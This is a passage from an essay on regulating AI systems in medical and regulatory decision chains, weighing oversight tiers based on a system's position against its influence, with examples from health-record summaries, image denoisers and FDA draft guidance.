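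People who read a summary don't always check the original, and perhaps they shouldn't. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which eight physicians answered questions about heart failure patients using summaries of their histories, with the full records available. The physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions, and were about as accurate on those (88.0%) as when they used the record (86.4%). They used the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about cardiac procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid a common heart drug. This is a good result for summaries, but the questions covered heart failure history, which the designers had built the summaries to contain. Questions about facts outside that template would be a harder test.

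Links from each claim to its source make checking faster, but people may ignore them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Professionals probably check more often, because most searches matter less than a medical decision. Verma and colleagues put references at the bottom of their summary, but physicians asked to see the source by hovering over a claim. Designers who want people to use links should make each check take only a second or two.

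Disclosure lets readers know that AI has transformed the material, which they can't reliably see for themselves. In *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes*, readers of brain scans tried to tell AI-reconstructed images from conventional ones. They were right 72% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, and individual readers ranged from 57% to 81%. A label would easily identify the reconstructed images, but it wouldn't show what the software changed. Scepticism alone also offers limited protection, since many of the shoppers in *First Impressions* distrusted AI summaries and followed them anyway. Disclosure is more useful as a condition for other safeguards, because readers need to know that an original exists before they can ask to see it.

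Sampled audits can find faults that individual readers miss. A hospital could reduce the radiologist's workload by running its detector on both the original and the denoised version of every scan, and sending the radiologist only those scans where the detector's marks differ. This would miss any lesion that the detector overlooks in both versions, so the radiologist should also check some scans at random. An audit mainly protects future patients, because it usually reveals a recurring fault after some patients have already received wrong results.

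The whole chain still needs to be tested with any of these criteria, and the European Commission's approach to combined systems also points towards this. A hospital can enter cases with known answers at the start of the chain, compare the final decisions with those answers, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates any part.

### In defence of position

The position rule is easier to apply than these measurements. A company knows before it sells a product whether that product cleans images or identifies diseases, and a regulator can check this quickly. Similar products from two companies will usually fall into the same category, and both companies can budget for the oversight.

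Influence is harder to know in advance because it depends on how the customer uses the system, as it did with SCHUFA's score. A summariser may be harmless where officials read the whole file but dangerous where they don't. It would be odd to hold the developer alone responsible for that difference.

Richer criteria can also be less reliable in practice. When Shebl and colleagues compared the FMEA teams' scores with those that staff had given to similar real incidents, they found no significant correlation for either severity or probability. Companies would also have a reason to choose scores that suit them. A crude rule that everyone applies the same way may work better than a refined one that depends on guesses, especially for the thousands of small tools that no regulator will examine closely.

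But some facts about silent errors are just as easy to establish before release. A company knows whether its system's output replaces the evidence or appears beside it, and whether users can open the original. Adding those two questions to a position rule would take very little effort and would identify many of the systems early in the chain whose errors later readers can't see.

### Position as a presumption

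As a compromise, regulators could use position to set the starting level of oversight, then raise or lower it based on evidence. For example, the denoiser would start in a lower tier than the detector, and a regulator would move it up if tests showed that it often changed diagnoses for the worse. The detector's maker could ask for lighter duties by showing that radiologists catch nearly all its errors.

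The closest existing framework is FDA's 2025 draft on AI in drug development, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It bases an AI model's risk on the consequence of a wrong decision and on the model's influence, meaning how much its output contributes compared with other evidence. It recommends that testing, documentation and oversight match that risk. A footnote adds that some risk methods also factor in whether people can detect the harm.

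In one FDA example, a model alone decides which drug trial participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The FDA rates the risk as high because the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high. In the second example, a vision system in a factory checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume is also serious, but staff independently measure a representative sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the system's influence as low and its risk as medium.

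As the vial example shows, auditing a sample of a system's outputs could justify lighter oversight. But a sample will probably miss a single bad vial. A hospital that audits 1% of its denoised scans could therefore justify a lower rating for recurring faults, but hardly any reduction for the risk that denoising removes a rare lesion from one patient's scan.

The effect of a presumption also depends on who has to produce the evidence. In the invented test of 1,000 patients, the excess disagreement was three points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6. Suppose the regulator's limit is five points. Because the interval includes five, the company would fail if it had to show that the excess is below the limit. If the regulator instead had to show that the excess is above the limit, it would fail on the same data, and the denoiser would stay in the lower tier.

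The maker of an early, lightly supervised system such as a denoiser has no reason to pay for a study that could increase its duties, whereas the maker of a closely supervised detector has good reason to pay for one that could reduce them. Outsiders can't do the denoiser study themselves because hospitals hold the scans, and the hospitals may have deleted the originals from before denoising. Silent errors also generate few complaints, so a presumption of low risk could stand for years because nobody had tested it.

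The compromise is therefore workable only if some duties apply from the beginning to systems early in the decision chain. Where the stakes are high and the output replaces the evidence, the developer could run one matched test on the hardest important task before release, and the user could keep originals long enough to audit a sample. Any further duties could depend on the results. A major update would restart the process, because a decision-change rate measured on one version of a denoiser may not hold for the next.
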